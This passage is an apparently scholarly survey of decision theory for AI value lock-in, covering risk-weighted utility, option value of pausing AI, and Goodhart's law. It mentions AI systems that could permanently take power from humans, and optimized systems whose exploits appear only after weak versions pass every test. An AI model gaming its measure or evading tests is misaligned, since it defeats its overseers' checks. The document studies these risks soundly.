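Concave utility also does not stop tiny reductions in the risk of extinction from outweighing everything else. Suppose the future will contain 10¹⁶ lives, except for a small risk of a catastrophe that would leave none. With linear utility, reducing that risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred times as much as saving a million people who would still die if the catastrophe happened. With the square-root curve, it is worth about two hundred times as much. Saving the million people adds little utility because the total will probably be enormous, and the curve is nearly flat there. Preventing extinction saves the whole future, including the first lives, where the curve is steepest.

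## May a rational agent be more cautious than expected utility allows?

An expected-utility maximizer can turn down a gamble with a higher expected value only if her utility function is nonlinear. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which builds on work by John Quiggin, allows caution even when utility is linear, because it adds the agent's attitude to risk as a third factor alongside probabilities and utilities.

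### The birdwatcher

Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, explains expected-utility theory with a birdwatcher called Sheila. She cares only about pleasure, and each new species gives her as much as the last, so we can measure her utility by counting new species. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49. At another she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and she thinks the two equally likely. The second reserve has an expected utility of 50, so the theory requires her to choose it. Pettigrew thinks it quite rational to prefer the first, where she doesn't risk seeing none.

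For an option with two possible outcomes, the risk-weighted expected utility is

worst utility + r(p) × (best utility − worst utility),

where p is the chance of the better outcome and r is the agent's risk function. This function rises continuously from 0 when p is 0 to 1 when p is 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is averse to risk, and the second reserve is worth only 0.25 × 100 = 25 to her. Sheila could be much less cautious than this and still choose the first reserve, since any value of r(0.5) below 0.49 is enough.

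In the running AI case, with utility equal to value and r(p) = p², fixing the system's values is worth 0.9² × 100 = 81, so the agent takes the sure 85. With the milder function r(p) = p^1.5, fixing the values is worth 85.4, so she narrowly prefers it.

If there are more than two outcomes, we start with the utility of the worst and add each increase in utility from one outcome to the next, multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. Suppose an option has a 10% chance of utility 0, a 30% chance of 40 and a 60% chance of 100. With r(p) = p², it is worth 0.81 × 40 + 0.36 × 60 = 54, although its expected utility is 72.

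### The Allais preferences

Sheila's choice alone doesn't require a new theory, because someone could insist that her utility must be concave. In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais described a pattern of preferences that no utility curve can explain. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, 2024) gives a simple version with a small benefit and a large one.

| Option | 1% chance | Another 1% chance | Remaining 98% |
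|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | Small | Small |
| B | Large | Nothing | Small |
| C | Large | Nothing | Nothing |
| D | Small | Small | Nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A is a sure thing, and C to D, because they will probably get nothing either way and may as well try for the large benefit. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, preferring A to B requires 0.02 × u(small) to be more than 0.01 × u(large), while preferring C to D requires it to be less. Together, the two preferences violate independence. A and B give the same result in the last column, and so do C and D, so only the first two columns should matter. In those columns, the two choices are identical.

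Risk-weighted theory allows an agent to prefer both A to B and C to D. For example, if r(p) = p² and the small and large benefits have utilities of 1 and 10, then A is worth 1 and B 0.981, while C is worth 0.001 and D 0.0004.

Defenders of expected utility can reply that getting nothing is a different outcome in each choice. Someone who picks B and gets nothing knows that she gave up a sure gain, and her regret makes the outcome worse. If we give that outcome a lower utility, both preferences can fit expected utility. Sheila may anticipate regret too. If her disappointment would be as bad as missing just over two species, that would be enough for her to choose the first reserve.

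This explanation is plausible for many everyday choices, but it fits a lock-in badly. To prefer the sure 85, the group would have to count its regret after a failure as a loss of more than 50, which is over half the value of the best possible future. If failure meant extinction, nobody would be left to feel regret. To justify her caution, an agent would have to rely on Buchak's more controversial claim that she may give a bad outcome more weight than its probability, even when the utilities already include everything she cares about in the outcomes.

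### Plans that come apart

Pettigrew considers an objection in which Sheila plans a second trip. She can again choose between a sure 49 species and a gamble, but this time the gamble will show her 100 if the migration *has* started and none if it hasn't. Taking each choice separately, she picks the safe reserve twice and sees 98 species. If she had gambled both times, she would have seen exactly 100, whether or not the migration had started.

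If Sheila doesn't know about the second trip when she makes the first choice, Pettigrew sees nothing troubling in this. Expected-utility maximizers can also end up with a combination of bets that is sure to lose if new evidence changes their credences between bets. If she does know about it, she can foresee that after a first gamble she would take the second to cancel out the risk. Her choice is therefore between 98 species and 100, and she picks 100.

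The reply works here because the two gambles offset each other, but it doesn't remove every conflict between an agent's plans and her later preferences. Suppose that if a coin lands tails, another group brings about the future worth 100 before ours can act. If it lands heads, our group must choose between fixing its AI system's values and taking the safe 85. With r(p) = p², the possible judgements are as follows.

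| When the group judges | Fix the values on heads | Take the safe outcome on heads |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 90.25 | 88.75 |
| After heads | 81 | 85 |

Before the toss, planning to fix the values if the coin lands heads gives the group a 95% chance of 100, and the 5% risk seems acceptable. After heads, the same gamble carries a 10% risk and the group no longer wants it, even though the odds of success on heads haven't changed and nobody has learned anything about the system. Money-pump arguments for independence are aimed at agents whose plans and later preferences conflict in this way.

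So the answer depends on how many events we group with the choice. Zhao's and Thoma's long-run arguments rely on the same fact, since a cautious agent who considers a lifetime of small gambles together accepts nearly all of them. A lock-in isn't part of such a series, but people could still judge it from today, from the start of the project, or from a time when some other group might still have solved the problem. A defender of risk-weighted theory has to say which of these viewpoints counts, and it is hard to see why the date of the calculation should matter for a decision that binds everyone afterwards.

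### Whose caution should count?

The group in the AI case isn't choosing only for itself. Buchak holds that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for them as if they had the most cautious reasonable attitude. In an example Pettigrew quotes, she says that if most people like chocolate ice cream, that can be a reason to buy it for an acquaintance, even though many people prefer vanilla. But if most people would take a certain risk, that isn't reason enough to take it on the acquaintance's behalf when a sizable minority would refuse.

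Pettigrew gives the example of a party of eight climbers roped together. Their leader must decide whether to go on, and if she falls, she will pull everyone down with her. All eight agree on the odds, how good it would be to reach the summit and how bad an injury would be, but five would go on and three would turn back. She has no time to ask them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back.

Still, he finds Buchak's rule too strong, because it would forbid a risk even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the other person would object. He proposes averaging the risk functions of the people affected, with extra weight for the more cautious, whenever someone might suffer harm. Suppose half of humanity has r(p) = p and the other half has r(p) = p². With equal weights, fixing the AI system's values is worth 85.5, so the group should fix them. If the cautious half gets 60% of the weight,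 fixing them is worth 84.6, so the group should take the safe option, worth 85.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that we have much reason to defer to other people's risk attitudes unless we act as their legal proxies or elected representatives. On Buchak's view, a risk attitude is a person's judgement about how to pursue her goals. We can care about her welfare without adopting that judgement.

If risk attitudes did determine what is good for people, a different problem would arise. Suppose Ann and Bob both have the Allais preferences. One policy gives Ann option A and Bob option C, and another gives Ann option B and Bob option D. Both prefer the first policy. But in every column of the table, the two policies provide the same pair of benefits and differ at most in who gets which. An impartial policymaker would seem to have no reason to prefer the first policy, and could hardly justify charging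 anyone else for it.

They offer another explanation of the climbing case, that the leader should not expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This would also explain why a surgeon may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if she doesn't know his general attitude to risk. It seems the better explanation, and it supports caution in the AI case too. But it makes the consent of the people affected the central issue, and a group could not obtain that consent by estimating those people's average risk function.

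Future people make averaging harder still. In one of Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's examples, a woman can have a child now, who will be either very happy or very unhappy and will grow up cautious, or wait and have a different child, who will certainly have a satisfactory life and will grow up loving risk. The cautious child's attitude favours waiting and the bold child's favours the gamble, so whichever child she has, that child's attitude favours the other choice. A lock-in could raise the same difficulty on a much larger scale, since an AI system's permanent values might shape both who is born and how they feel about risk.

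Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, distinguishes two ways to combine people's attitudes to risk. We can add up everyone's welfare in each possible outcome and then apply a single risk function to the totals, as Pettigrew does. Or we can first evaluate each person's prospects using her own risk function and then combine the results. Mogensen thinks respect for people's attitudes requires the second method. But that method conflicts with consequentialism, the view that only the goodness of outcomes matters, and it may not work when a choice affects who will exist. This is a serious problem for anyone who appeals to such respect in decisions about the far future.

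### An argument for hastening extinction

Pettigrew uses risk-weighted theory to reach a conclusion he finds troubling. He imagines a donor who can do nothing, give to a Quiet End Foundation that works for a painless end to humanity, or give to a Happy Future Fund that works for a long and happy future. One unit of utility is a year of extraordinarily happy human life. The table shows changes in units of 1 in 10 billion.

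| Future | Utility | Chance if the donor does nothing | Change from Quiet End Foundation | Change from Happy Future Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million | −2 | +3 |
| Middling | 10¹³ | about 99.9% | −2 | +2 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000 | +6 | −6 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion | −2 | +1 |

The Happy Future Fund slightly raises the chance of a long miserable future because its work may lengthen the future without making it happy. Pettigrew gives the example of research on dangerous viruses, which could help scientists develop vaccines but could also let someone hold whole societies to ransom.

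Giving to the Happy Future Fund has the highest expected utility. It adds about 2 billion units compared with doing nothing, while giving to the Quiet End Foundation loses about 2,000. The ranking reverses with r(p) = p^1.5. Giving to the Happy Future Fund then loses about 1.5 billion units, and giving to the Quiet End Foundation gains about 3 billion.

This agent is not unusually cautious. She would value about 35 species for certain as much as Sheila's even chance of 100 or none, and she would narrowly accept the gamble in the AI case. The reversal happens because r(p) = p^1.5 is almost flat near 0 and steep near 1. The chance of the long happy future is tiny, so a small increase in it barely changes r(p). The same increase in the chance of the long miserable future counts about a thousand times as much, because it lowers the probability of avoiding the worst, which is close to 1.

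The result therefore depends on the long happy future being very unlikely. If its chance were above about 36% and the charities changed the probabilities by the same amounts, the same agent would give to the Happy Future Fund. Expected utility would also favour the Quiet End Foundation if the long miserable future were more than about 1.7 times as bad as the long happy one is good.

Pettigrew also argues that if we should give extra weight to cautious people's attitudes when choosing for others, then even a donor who loves risk may have to support extinction. One objection is that people in a happy future might evolve to be bolder, which could shift the average attitude to risk. He replies that those people would be the lucky ones, and that the people who would suffer in a miserable future deserve more say.

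In a later version, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2024), Pettigrew makes the charities' effects less arbitrary. Extinction has a chance of 1 in 100, the long happy future 1 in 100,000 and the long miserable one 1 in 10 million. The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, the Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount, and the other three probabilities rise or fall in proportion to their size. Preventing extinction thus adds a hundred times as much probability to the happy future as to the miserable one. An agent with r(p) = p^1.5 still prefers the Quiet End Foundation, but she would switch to the Happy Future Fund if the chance of the long miserable future were below about 1 in 24 million. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of three, so even a donor who accepts the theory can't use the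 model to decide which charity to support.

Pettigrew presents the argument as a challenge to people who want to improve the far future by maximizing expected value, not as a recommendation to hasten extinction, and he hopes that it goes wrong somewhere. One possible reply is to count art, science and other achievements as good in themselves, since they would make the happy future better without making the miserable one worse. He suspects that we would then be adjusting our values to avoid an unwelcome answer.

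### Caution about what?

In the AI case, the outcome worth 0 was the worst possible, so caution favoured the safe option worth 85. In Pettigrew's model, extinction is only the second-worst outcome. An agent who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes will accept more risk of extinction if this makes lasting misery less likely, whereas someone who follows Maxipok counts both as existential catastrophes and tries to avoid both. The value of a lock-in depends heavily on what failure would be like. If the 10% chance of failure meant a future of suffering worth −100, an agent with r(p) = p² would value fixing the system's values at −100 + 0.81 × 200 = 62, compared with 81 if failure left nothing, an outcome worth 0.

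Even so, fear of a miserable future is a poor reason to work for extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that people can work directly against the causes of such a future, such as permanent totalitarianism. However cautious the agent is, shifting a given amount of probability from a miserable future to a happy or middling one is better than shifting it to extinction. They also doubt that a painless end is possible, since nearly everyone would have to choose to stop having children. More realistic means, such as war, could themselves lead to a long miserable future. These are persuasive objections to the charity, but a risk-weighted agent might still choose extinction if the only alternative were an unimproved future.

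They also describe a case in which the theory gives a strange answer about the means. Suppose all civilisations, on our planet and a nearby one, have a 70% chance of becoming utopias worth 100 each and a 30% chance of becoming dystopias worth −100 each. An extinct planet is worth 0. An agent with r(p) = p² values this gamble at −2 for one planet, so she would prefer a planet to have no civilisation. Our planet can go extinct now, or later, after developing a technology that has a 50% chance of letting us prevent civilisation on the other planet as well.

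Going extinct later gives her a chance to stop a gamble she thinks is not worth taking, yet she values going extinct later at −15.5 and going extinct now at −2. The technology would halve the chances of both utopia and dystopia on the other planet, but this would cut utopia's weight from 49% to about 12% and dystopia's only from 51% to about 28%. It is hard to accept that someone should avoid a chance to prevent what she wants to prevent.

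### Different kinds of caution in practice

Caution can have less dramatic effects on ordinary donations. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving?* defends dividing money between charities instead of giving it all to the most promising one. Suppose two charities each have an independent 50% chance of turning a whole donation into 100 units of good, or half the donation into 50. Every way of dividing the donation has an expected value of 50, but with the risk function r(p) = p², giving everything to one charity is worth 25 and splitting the money equally is worth 31.25.

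The research organisation Rethink Priorities has calculated how several kinds of risk aversion affect the case for different causes. Its *Causes and uncertainty* compares helping insects, which are numerous but may not be sentient, with helping animals such as chickens, which very probably are. One kind of risk aversion favours insects more than expected value does, and two other kinds favour them less.

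Caution can favor either of two options with the same expected value, depending on what it is applied to. Suppose there is a 10% chance that insects can suffer, in which case the world contains an extra 10,000 units of suffering. A donor can either prevent 1,000 of those units, if they exist, or do 100 units of good for chickens for certain, so both gifts have an expected value of 100. If she applies r(p) = p² to the total value of the world, helping insects scores −1,710 and helping chickens −1,800, because helping insects makes the worst case less bad. If she applies the same function to the difference her own gift makes, helping insects scores 10 and helping chickens 100, because a gift to insects will probably achieve nothing.

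Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* extends the comparison to other causes, including preventing existential catastrophes. Clatterbuck (2024) reports in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* that different models of risk often lead to different recommendations about projects against existential risk, though for some projects the recommendations are the same. Rethink Priorities doesn't think any argument for one of these theories is decisive, so it plans to calculate risk-weighted values alongside expected values and look for projects that do well on several theories. Its example of a project that does so when we count only the next few generations is campaigning to persuade companies to treat chickens better.

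## When is it better to wait than to make an irreversible choice?

So far, the group in the running AI case has had to choose between fixing the system's values now and taking the safe future worth 85. In practice it could also wait. Suppose testing would show for certain whether fixing the values would succeed, and the safe future would still be available afterwards. The group would then fix the values if the tests went well and take the safe future if they didn't. This plan gives it a 90% chance of a future worth 100 and a 10% chance of one worth 85.

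Agents who disagree about the original choice can still agree to wait. The agent with linear utility, who would otherwise fix the values at once, would give up as much as 8.5 units of value for the chance to wait. The agent with the square-root curve, who would otherwise take the safe 85, would give up about 13.4, and the risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² would give up about 12.2. If waiting means giving up less than 8.5 units, all three would wait, and the group does not have to settle how cautious to be.

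### What an open choice is worth

The choice is harder with different numbers, given here as utilities, which already include the group's attitude to risk. Fixing the values now has an 80% chance of yielding 100 and a 20% chance of yielding 0. A safe alternative yields 50 in either case. Waiting reveals which case holds but lowers the utility of either option by 5.

| Plan | Good case (80%) | Bad case (20%) | Expected utility |
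|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the values now | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Take the safe alternative now | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wait, learn, then choose | 95 | 45 | 85 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then fix the values | 95 | −5 | 75 |

Waiting is the best plan only because the group can change its mind in the bad case. Economists use the term "option value", or "quasi-option value", for the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in 1974, as did Claude Henry.

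Fisher (1997) restates their model in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. A planner can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods, but cannot undo development. At the start of the second period, she learns how much benefit preservation (P) and development (D) would each bring from then on. If she has not yet developed the land, she can pick whichever is better, so her expected benefit is E[max(P, D)]. If she ignores that she will learn this, she values the undeveloped land at only max(E[P], E[D]), the larger of the two averages. The difference between these quantities is the option value. It is never negative, because choosing the better option in each case does at least as well as choosing the same option in every case. In the AI example the two quantities are 90 and 80, so the option value is 10, and waiting is better if it loses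 less than 10 in other benefits.

The result does not depend on risk aversion or a special rule for irreversible choices. Expected utility already favours waiting here once we include the option to wait and then decide. The common mistake is to leave that option out. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, replaced uncertain future benefits with their averages. He also shows that the model is equivalent to Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's theory of business investment, in which a firm may sensibly put off building a profitable-looking factory until it knows the price of the factory's product.

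### What the group could learn

The OECD notes that this reasoning requires an opportunity to learn, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. The information also has to be good enough to change the decision. Suppose the tests give the right answer only 90% of the time, whichever case holds. Acting on them is then worth 85 before the cost of waiting and 80 after it, the same as fixing the values now. Tests that are right 80% of the time add nothing, because even after a bad result the chance of success would still be 50%, and the group would have no reason to prefer the safe alternative.

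Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whatever the planner did with the land. Much of the information people want about AI may instead come from building and studying systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to learn much from. He thought that slowing down now to gain "an extra year or two" for alignment work, however, could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom's timing paper relies on a similar idea when it favours pausing after the system exists but before anyone deploys it.

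Waiting can also be dangerous. If there is a probability q of losing everything before the answer comes, waiting has an expected utility of 90(1 − q) − 5, which falls below 80 once q exceeds about 5.6%.

The length of the wait also matters because the risk accumulates. Suppose the only downside of waiting is a 1% risk each year of losing everything. The group should then wait only if the chance of getting the answer is at least 8% a year, which means an average wait of at most about twelve years. If the risk is 5% a year, that chance must be at least 42%, and the average wait can be at most about two and a half years. People who agree about everything else can therefore disagree about a pause because they expect the research to take different lengths of time.

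### Better information and flexibility

In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) found it only partly true that people should stay more flexible the more they expect to learn. He counts one source of information as better than another if everybody would do at least as well with it as with the other.

For an all-or-nothing choice, better information can only raise the value of waiting. If a group fixes an AI system's values now, it can't use what people learn later, so the value of fixing them now doesn't depend on that information. A group that would wait for a poor test will therefore also wait for a better one, if the drawbacks and risks of waiting are the same.

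Many choices come in degrees, and for these the prospect of learning more can favor committing either less or more now. Epstein's planner, who decides how much farmland to pave over, should pave less if she expects to learn more. But the effect is less clear for someone who divides her wealth between three periods, and who keeps her options open by saving because she can't recover what she spends in the first. If she expects better information about future returns, she has a reason to save more, since she can invest her savings more wisely, but also a reason to save less, since she can expect to do better with whatever she has left.

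Suppose she has 100 and does not discount the future. Her savings earn no return between the first two periods, and after that they either quadruple or shrink to a quarter, with equal probability. If her relative risk aversion is ½, expecting to learn the return in advance raises her first-period savings from 71.9 to 73.8. If her relative risk aversion is 2, it lowers them from 71.1 to 70.3. With logarithmic utility, it makes no difference.

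How quickly to develop AI, and how much authority to give it, are also matters of degree. A government that expects much better safety research in ten years might take fewer risks now so that it can benefit from that research, or more risks because it expects to cope better later. However, Epstein's exceptions may not be common. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher argue in *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect* that the usual preference for flexibility holds more widely than economists recognise.

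### Could anyone fix values for good?

If people could easily replace an AI system's values later, there would be little reason to wait. Suppose that in the bad case there is a probability s that someone later replaces the values and secures the alternative worth 50. Ignoring any harm in the meantime, locking in the values now is worth 80 + 10s, which beats waiting if s is above 50%.

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, an early Cold Takes blog post, an advocate of the idea that AI could stabilise societies for billions of years called his own discussion "pretty hand-wavy" and said that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives a much more detailed argument and concludes that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to preserve a wide range of values, and to build institutions that pursue them, for millions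 and plausibly trillions of years.

A written constitution leaves much open to interpretation. One argument starts from the possibility that an institution could instead preserve an entire artificial mind and ask for its judgement about each new situation. Digital error correction would keep every copy exact.

Keeping working systems loyal is harder because they must keep learning, which might change their values. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and an AI system's might be too. Besides going back to the original for important decisions, the institution could have many systems with slightly different histories vote, so that random changes cancel out. As a last resort, it could forbid philosophical inquiry that might unsettle its values.

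The institution would also need to survive. If it already dominated the world, it could watch potential rivals and stop them from building comparable weapons or leaving its territory. Supervolcanoes and asteroids would threaten it mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks the sun, so it would need other sources of energy. Finnveden and his co-authors think only an alien civilisation, the eventual exhaustion of usable resources or a disruption of the whole universe would clearly be beyond its control.

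The parts of this argument rest on very different evidence. Error correction is ordinary engineering, but nobody yet knows how to reliably give a highly capable AI system a chosen set of values. The three expect that enough time and effort would solve this problem, and think it more likely than not that an institution could then practically eliminate internal drift. These are judgements about what is feasible with technology that doesn't exist, and the three allow that hardly anyone may want an institution whose goals they could never change. Forethought's 2025 essay on persistent path-dependence goes a little further, calling such events likely enough to deserve work now.

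A group's technique for locking in its values might fail, but that is a poor reason to expect that the group will get to choose again. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that people who keep building more capable AI without solving this problem could permanently lose power to systems with other goals.

### A year without science

Waiting can be worthwhile even if nobody learns anything, provided it shortens the time people spend in danger. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, uses this idea to ask whether the world would be better off if all science stopped for a year. The danger in his model is engineered pandemics, not AI. A "time of perils" begins once biology has advanced far enough for small groups to design deadly viruses. It ends when something else transforms society, which Clancy gives a 2% chance each year.

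A pause delays the start of the perils by a year but not their end, so people face one fewer dangerous year, but later generations are slightly poorer and die slightly younger. If the viruses kill people without ending civilisation, the pause is worthwhile only if the perils raise everyone's yearly risk of death by more than 0.1545 percentage points. Clancy takes his estimates from a forecasting tournament that included biosecurity experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong records in short-term forecasting. The superforecasters' answers imply an increase of 0.0021 points and the experts' answers imply 0.0385, both well below the threshold.

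The possibility of extinction changes the result because the pause then also protects whatever future comes after the time of perils. Clancy calculates how valuable that future has to be for the pause to be the better choice. The ranges in the table come from two ways of modelling health.

| Forecasters | Yearly risk of extinction during the perils | Value of the later future above which the pause is better |
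|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1 in 625,000 | 18,967 to 90,964 years of the world's present welfare |
| Biosecurity experts | 1 in 4,375 | 95 to 472 years of the world's present welfare |

For the lowest of these figures, the extra dangerous year puts about 95 ÷ 4,375 ≈ 0.022 years of present welfare at risk, or about eight days. A year of science is worth roughly the same amount in this version of the model. On the experts' estimates, someone who expects even a few more centuries like the present one has good reason to favour the pause.

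Clancy thinks there is a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth than the experts. Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. Those most worried about AI also gave a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid strike, more than ten times the probability that the least worried did, which suggests general pessimism. These are reasonable grounds for discounting the experts, but only 14 of them took part, and nobody will be able to check the long-range forecasts for decades.

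He also sees an even chance that the dangerous knowledge already exists, which would make a pause useless, and an even chance that faster science would help end the perils sooner. Multiplying these figures gives about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the risk. He accepts that the losses in those cases could still outweigh the gains in all the others, but he is reluctant to extrapolate so far from a model. The same figures also give a 6% chance that the experts are right, that it is not too late, and that faster science would make people safer, in which case a pause would make extinction more likely.

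None of these numbers apply to a pause in AI, because Clancy assumes AI would keep advancing while other science stopped, though his reasoning still applies. If a one-year pause in AI merely postponed a gamble with a 10% risk of ruin, people would gain one more ordinary year and then face the same gamble. They would reduce the risk only if they used the year to learn something or to take precautions they would not otherwise have taken.

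### Delay can be irreversible too

People who die during a pause can't benefit from cures that come after it, so their deaths are part of the loss from waiting. No later discovery can make up for these deaths, but their irreversibility doesn't give them extra weight. If each year of waiting reduced the value by 5, a two-year wait for the answer would be worth 80, no better than acting at once. The actual loss depends mostly on whom we count, and Bostrom reaches his high figures for acceptable risk by counting only people alive now.

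A rival may also act during the delay, so the danger of waiting depends on how likely the rival is to act first and what it would do. In the example, if k is the chance that a rival fixes its own system's values first and v is the expected utility of the resulting future, waiting is worth 90(1 − k) + kv − 5.

| Expected utility if the rival acts first | Largest chance of this at which waiting is at least as good |
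|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 40 | 10% |
| 60 | 17% |
| 80 | 50% |

A group that sees no value in its rival's success will hurry at a much smaller risk of the rival acting first than a group that thinks the rival would do about as well as itself. If two groups would be equally happy with either one's success, both would rather wait, and each only needs to know that the other is waiting too. If each cares only about its own values, an agreement to wait is harder to keep, because each could gain by secretly going first.

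People now disagree about a similar choice, whether to pause AI development. In November 2026, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing it was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China, so the two countries would probably need an agreement. He would pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. If China raced ahead anyway, he would resume development only as fast as needed to avoid losing to it.

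An agreement with rivals could matter more than better tests. If rivals create a 10% chance of losing everything, waiting is worth 76 and the group should act now. An agreement that cut this chance to 2% would raise the value of waiting to 83.2.

Anthropic's own commitment is much smaller. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026) calls this inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Two weeks could still be useful, but only if tests in that time might change what the company does next.

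Waiting may not preserve humanity's options, even if no group deliberately makes a permanent choice. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that the world's values might settle by default once technology stops changing much, people stop dying of old age, and anyone can cheaply build AI systems that reliably pursue any goal. Independent groups that set off into space in different directions could also make worldwide agreement permanently impossible. Democracy or other humane institutions might even need some forms of stability to survive, so someone who postpones every lasting commitment could lose the institutions they hoped to protect.

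The means of enforcing a pause could also become permanent. In Forethought's example, a world government makes the future 5% less valuable. If enforcing the wait had the same effect, waiting would be worth 0.95 × 90 − 5 = 80.5, barely more than fixing the values now.

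## Should an AI system's permanent values be chosen by expected utility?

In the running AI case, permanently setting the system's values had a 90% chance of success, but the designers would first have to choose those values. Suppose they can't wait any longer, are unsure what makes a future good, and must give the system one permanent objective. Whatever they write down will be an imperfect measure of what they care about.

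According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Strongly optimizing an imperfect measure can make it less accurate, because some options score highly for reasons unrelated to what it was meant to measure.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a system with three possible answers to a question. It normally gives the first answer 49% of the time, the second 49% and the third 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but an imperfect measure rates them at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The measure ranks the two common answers correctly, but it rates the third highest. A system that maximizes the measure therefore always gives the third answer, and average quality falls from 0.743 to 0.4.

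### Three accounts of value

The designers could list several accounts of what makes a future good and choose the objective with the highest expected utility across all of them. Suppose they consider three accounts, in which what matters is people's happiness, their getting what they want, or their freedom to run their own lives. Objective A is to make people as happy as possible, even by running their lives for them. Objective B is a compromise. The table gives the utility of each objective under each account.

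| Objective | Happiness (credence 0.6) | Desire (credence 0.3) | Freedom (credence 0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | −150 | 57 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 20 | 53 |

Expected utility favours A, but not by much. If the designers raise their credence in the freedom account to 0.12 and lower their credence in the happiness account to 0.58, B has the higher expected utility, at 52.2 to 52. Hardly anyone could defend a credence in a moral theory to within two percentage points. Choosing A would lose only 0.2 in expected utility if those credences were right, but it would lose 38 if the right credences were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

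The scales are a bigger problem. If we double the freedom account's scores to −300 and 40, B wins by 55 to 42, and scaling them up by about 24% would be enough to put B ahead. The choice of zero for each account doesn't matter, because adding the same number to both scores in a column changes both expected utilities equally. But the designers need an exchange rate between happiness and freedom. They can use the happiness account to compare amounts of happiness and the freedom account to compare amounts of freedom, but they can't use either to work out how much of one is worth how much of the other.

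In *When Goodharting is optimal*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2019) recommends putting all the accounts on a common scale before mixing them. A commenter on the piece points out that changing an account's scale has the same effect as changing its credence. Doubling the freedom account's scores is like changing the three credences to about 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18, so a designer who thinks she is only choosing units may be nearly doubling an account's influence.

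Armstrong admits that every standard way of putting the accounts on a common scale introduces distortions. One method gives the best option on each account a 1 and the worst a 0. With only A and B as options, A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4, because each option's total is the combined weight of the accounts that favor it. Adding an objective that scores −100, 40 and −150 widens the range of the happiness scores, which raises B's total to 0.88 and leaves A's at 0.6. This happens even though nobody would choose the added objective, which is no better than A on any account and worse than B on all of them.

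### What repetition would reveal

If the designers were setting objectives for a hundred replaceable systems, they would discover many of their mistakes. People living under objective A might protest how little control they had, and the designers could give freedom more weight next time.

Designers who could choose repeatedly would also learn how far to trust their estimates. Suppose ten objectives are each really worth 50, and the designers' estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10. The objective that looks best will then appear to be worth about 65. After enough choices, the designers would notice that results fell about 15 short of their estimates, and correct for it. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski argues that this kind of learning solves much of the problem, though not for extreme cases that people have rarely encountered.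 If the choice is permanent, the designers discover the shortfall only when it is too late to correct it.

Testing the system beforehand may not reveal the worst errors either. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four forms of Goodhart's law, which tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization. In the last form, adversaries exploit the measure. When the system's own optimization produces these adversaries, they appear only once that optimization is powerful enough, so a weak version of the system could pass every test.

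### Guarding against the worst case

The maximin rule picks the option whose worst outcome is best. A's worst score is −150 and B's is 20, so the rule picks B. It doesn't use credences, which is attractive if nobody trusts them, but it would pick B even if the freedom account had a credence of one in a trillion.

Maximin also requires more comparison between accounts than expected utility does, because its result depends on where each account's zero is set. If we subtract 300 from both happiness scores, A still leads by 4 in expected utility, but its worst score is now −200 and B's is −240, so A is the maximin choice.

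In a later post, *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong objects that taking the minimum ignores trade-offs. If the only alternative to A scored −149 on every account, designers using maximin would pick it, giving up 249 on the happiness account and 189 on the desire account to gain 1 on the freedom account. A commenter replies that looking for the worst case makes sense against an opponent, such as someone who lays landmines where they are most likely to hit us. Nobody chooses which account of value is correct in order to harm the designers, so this defence doesn't directly apply here.

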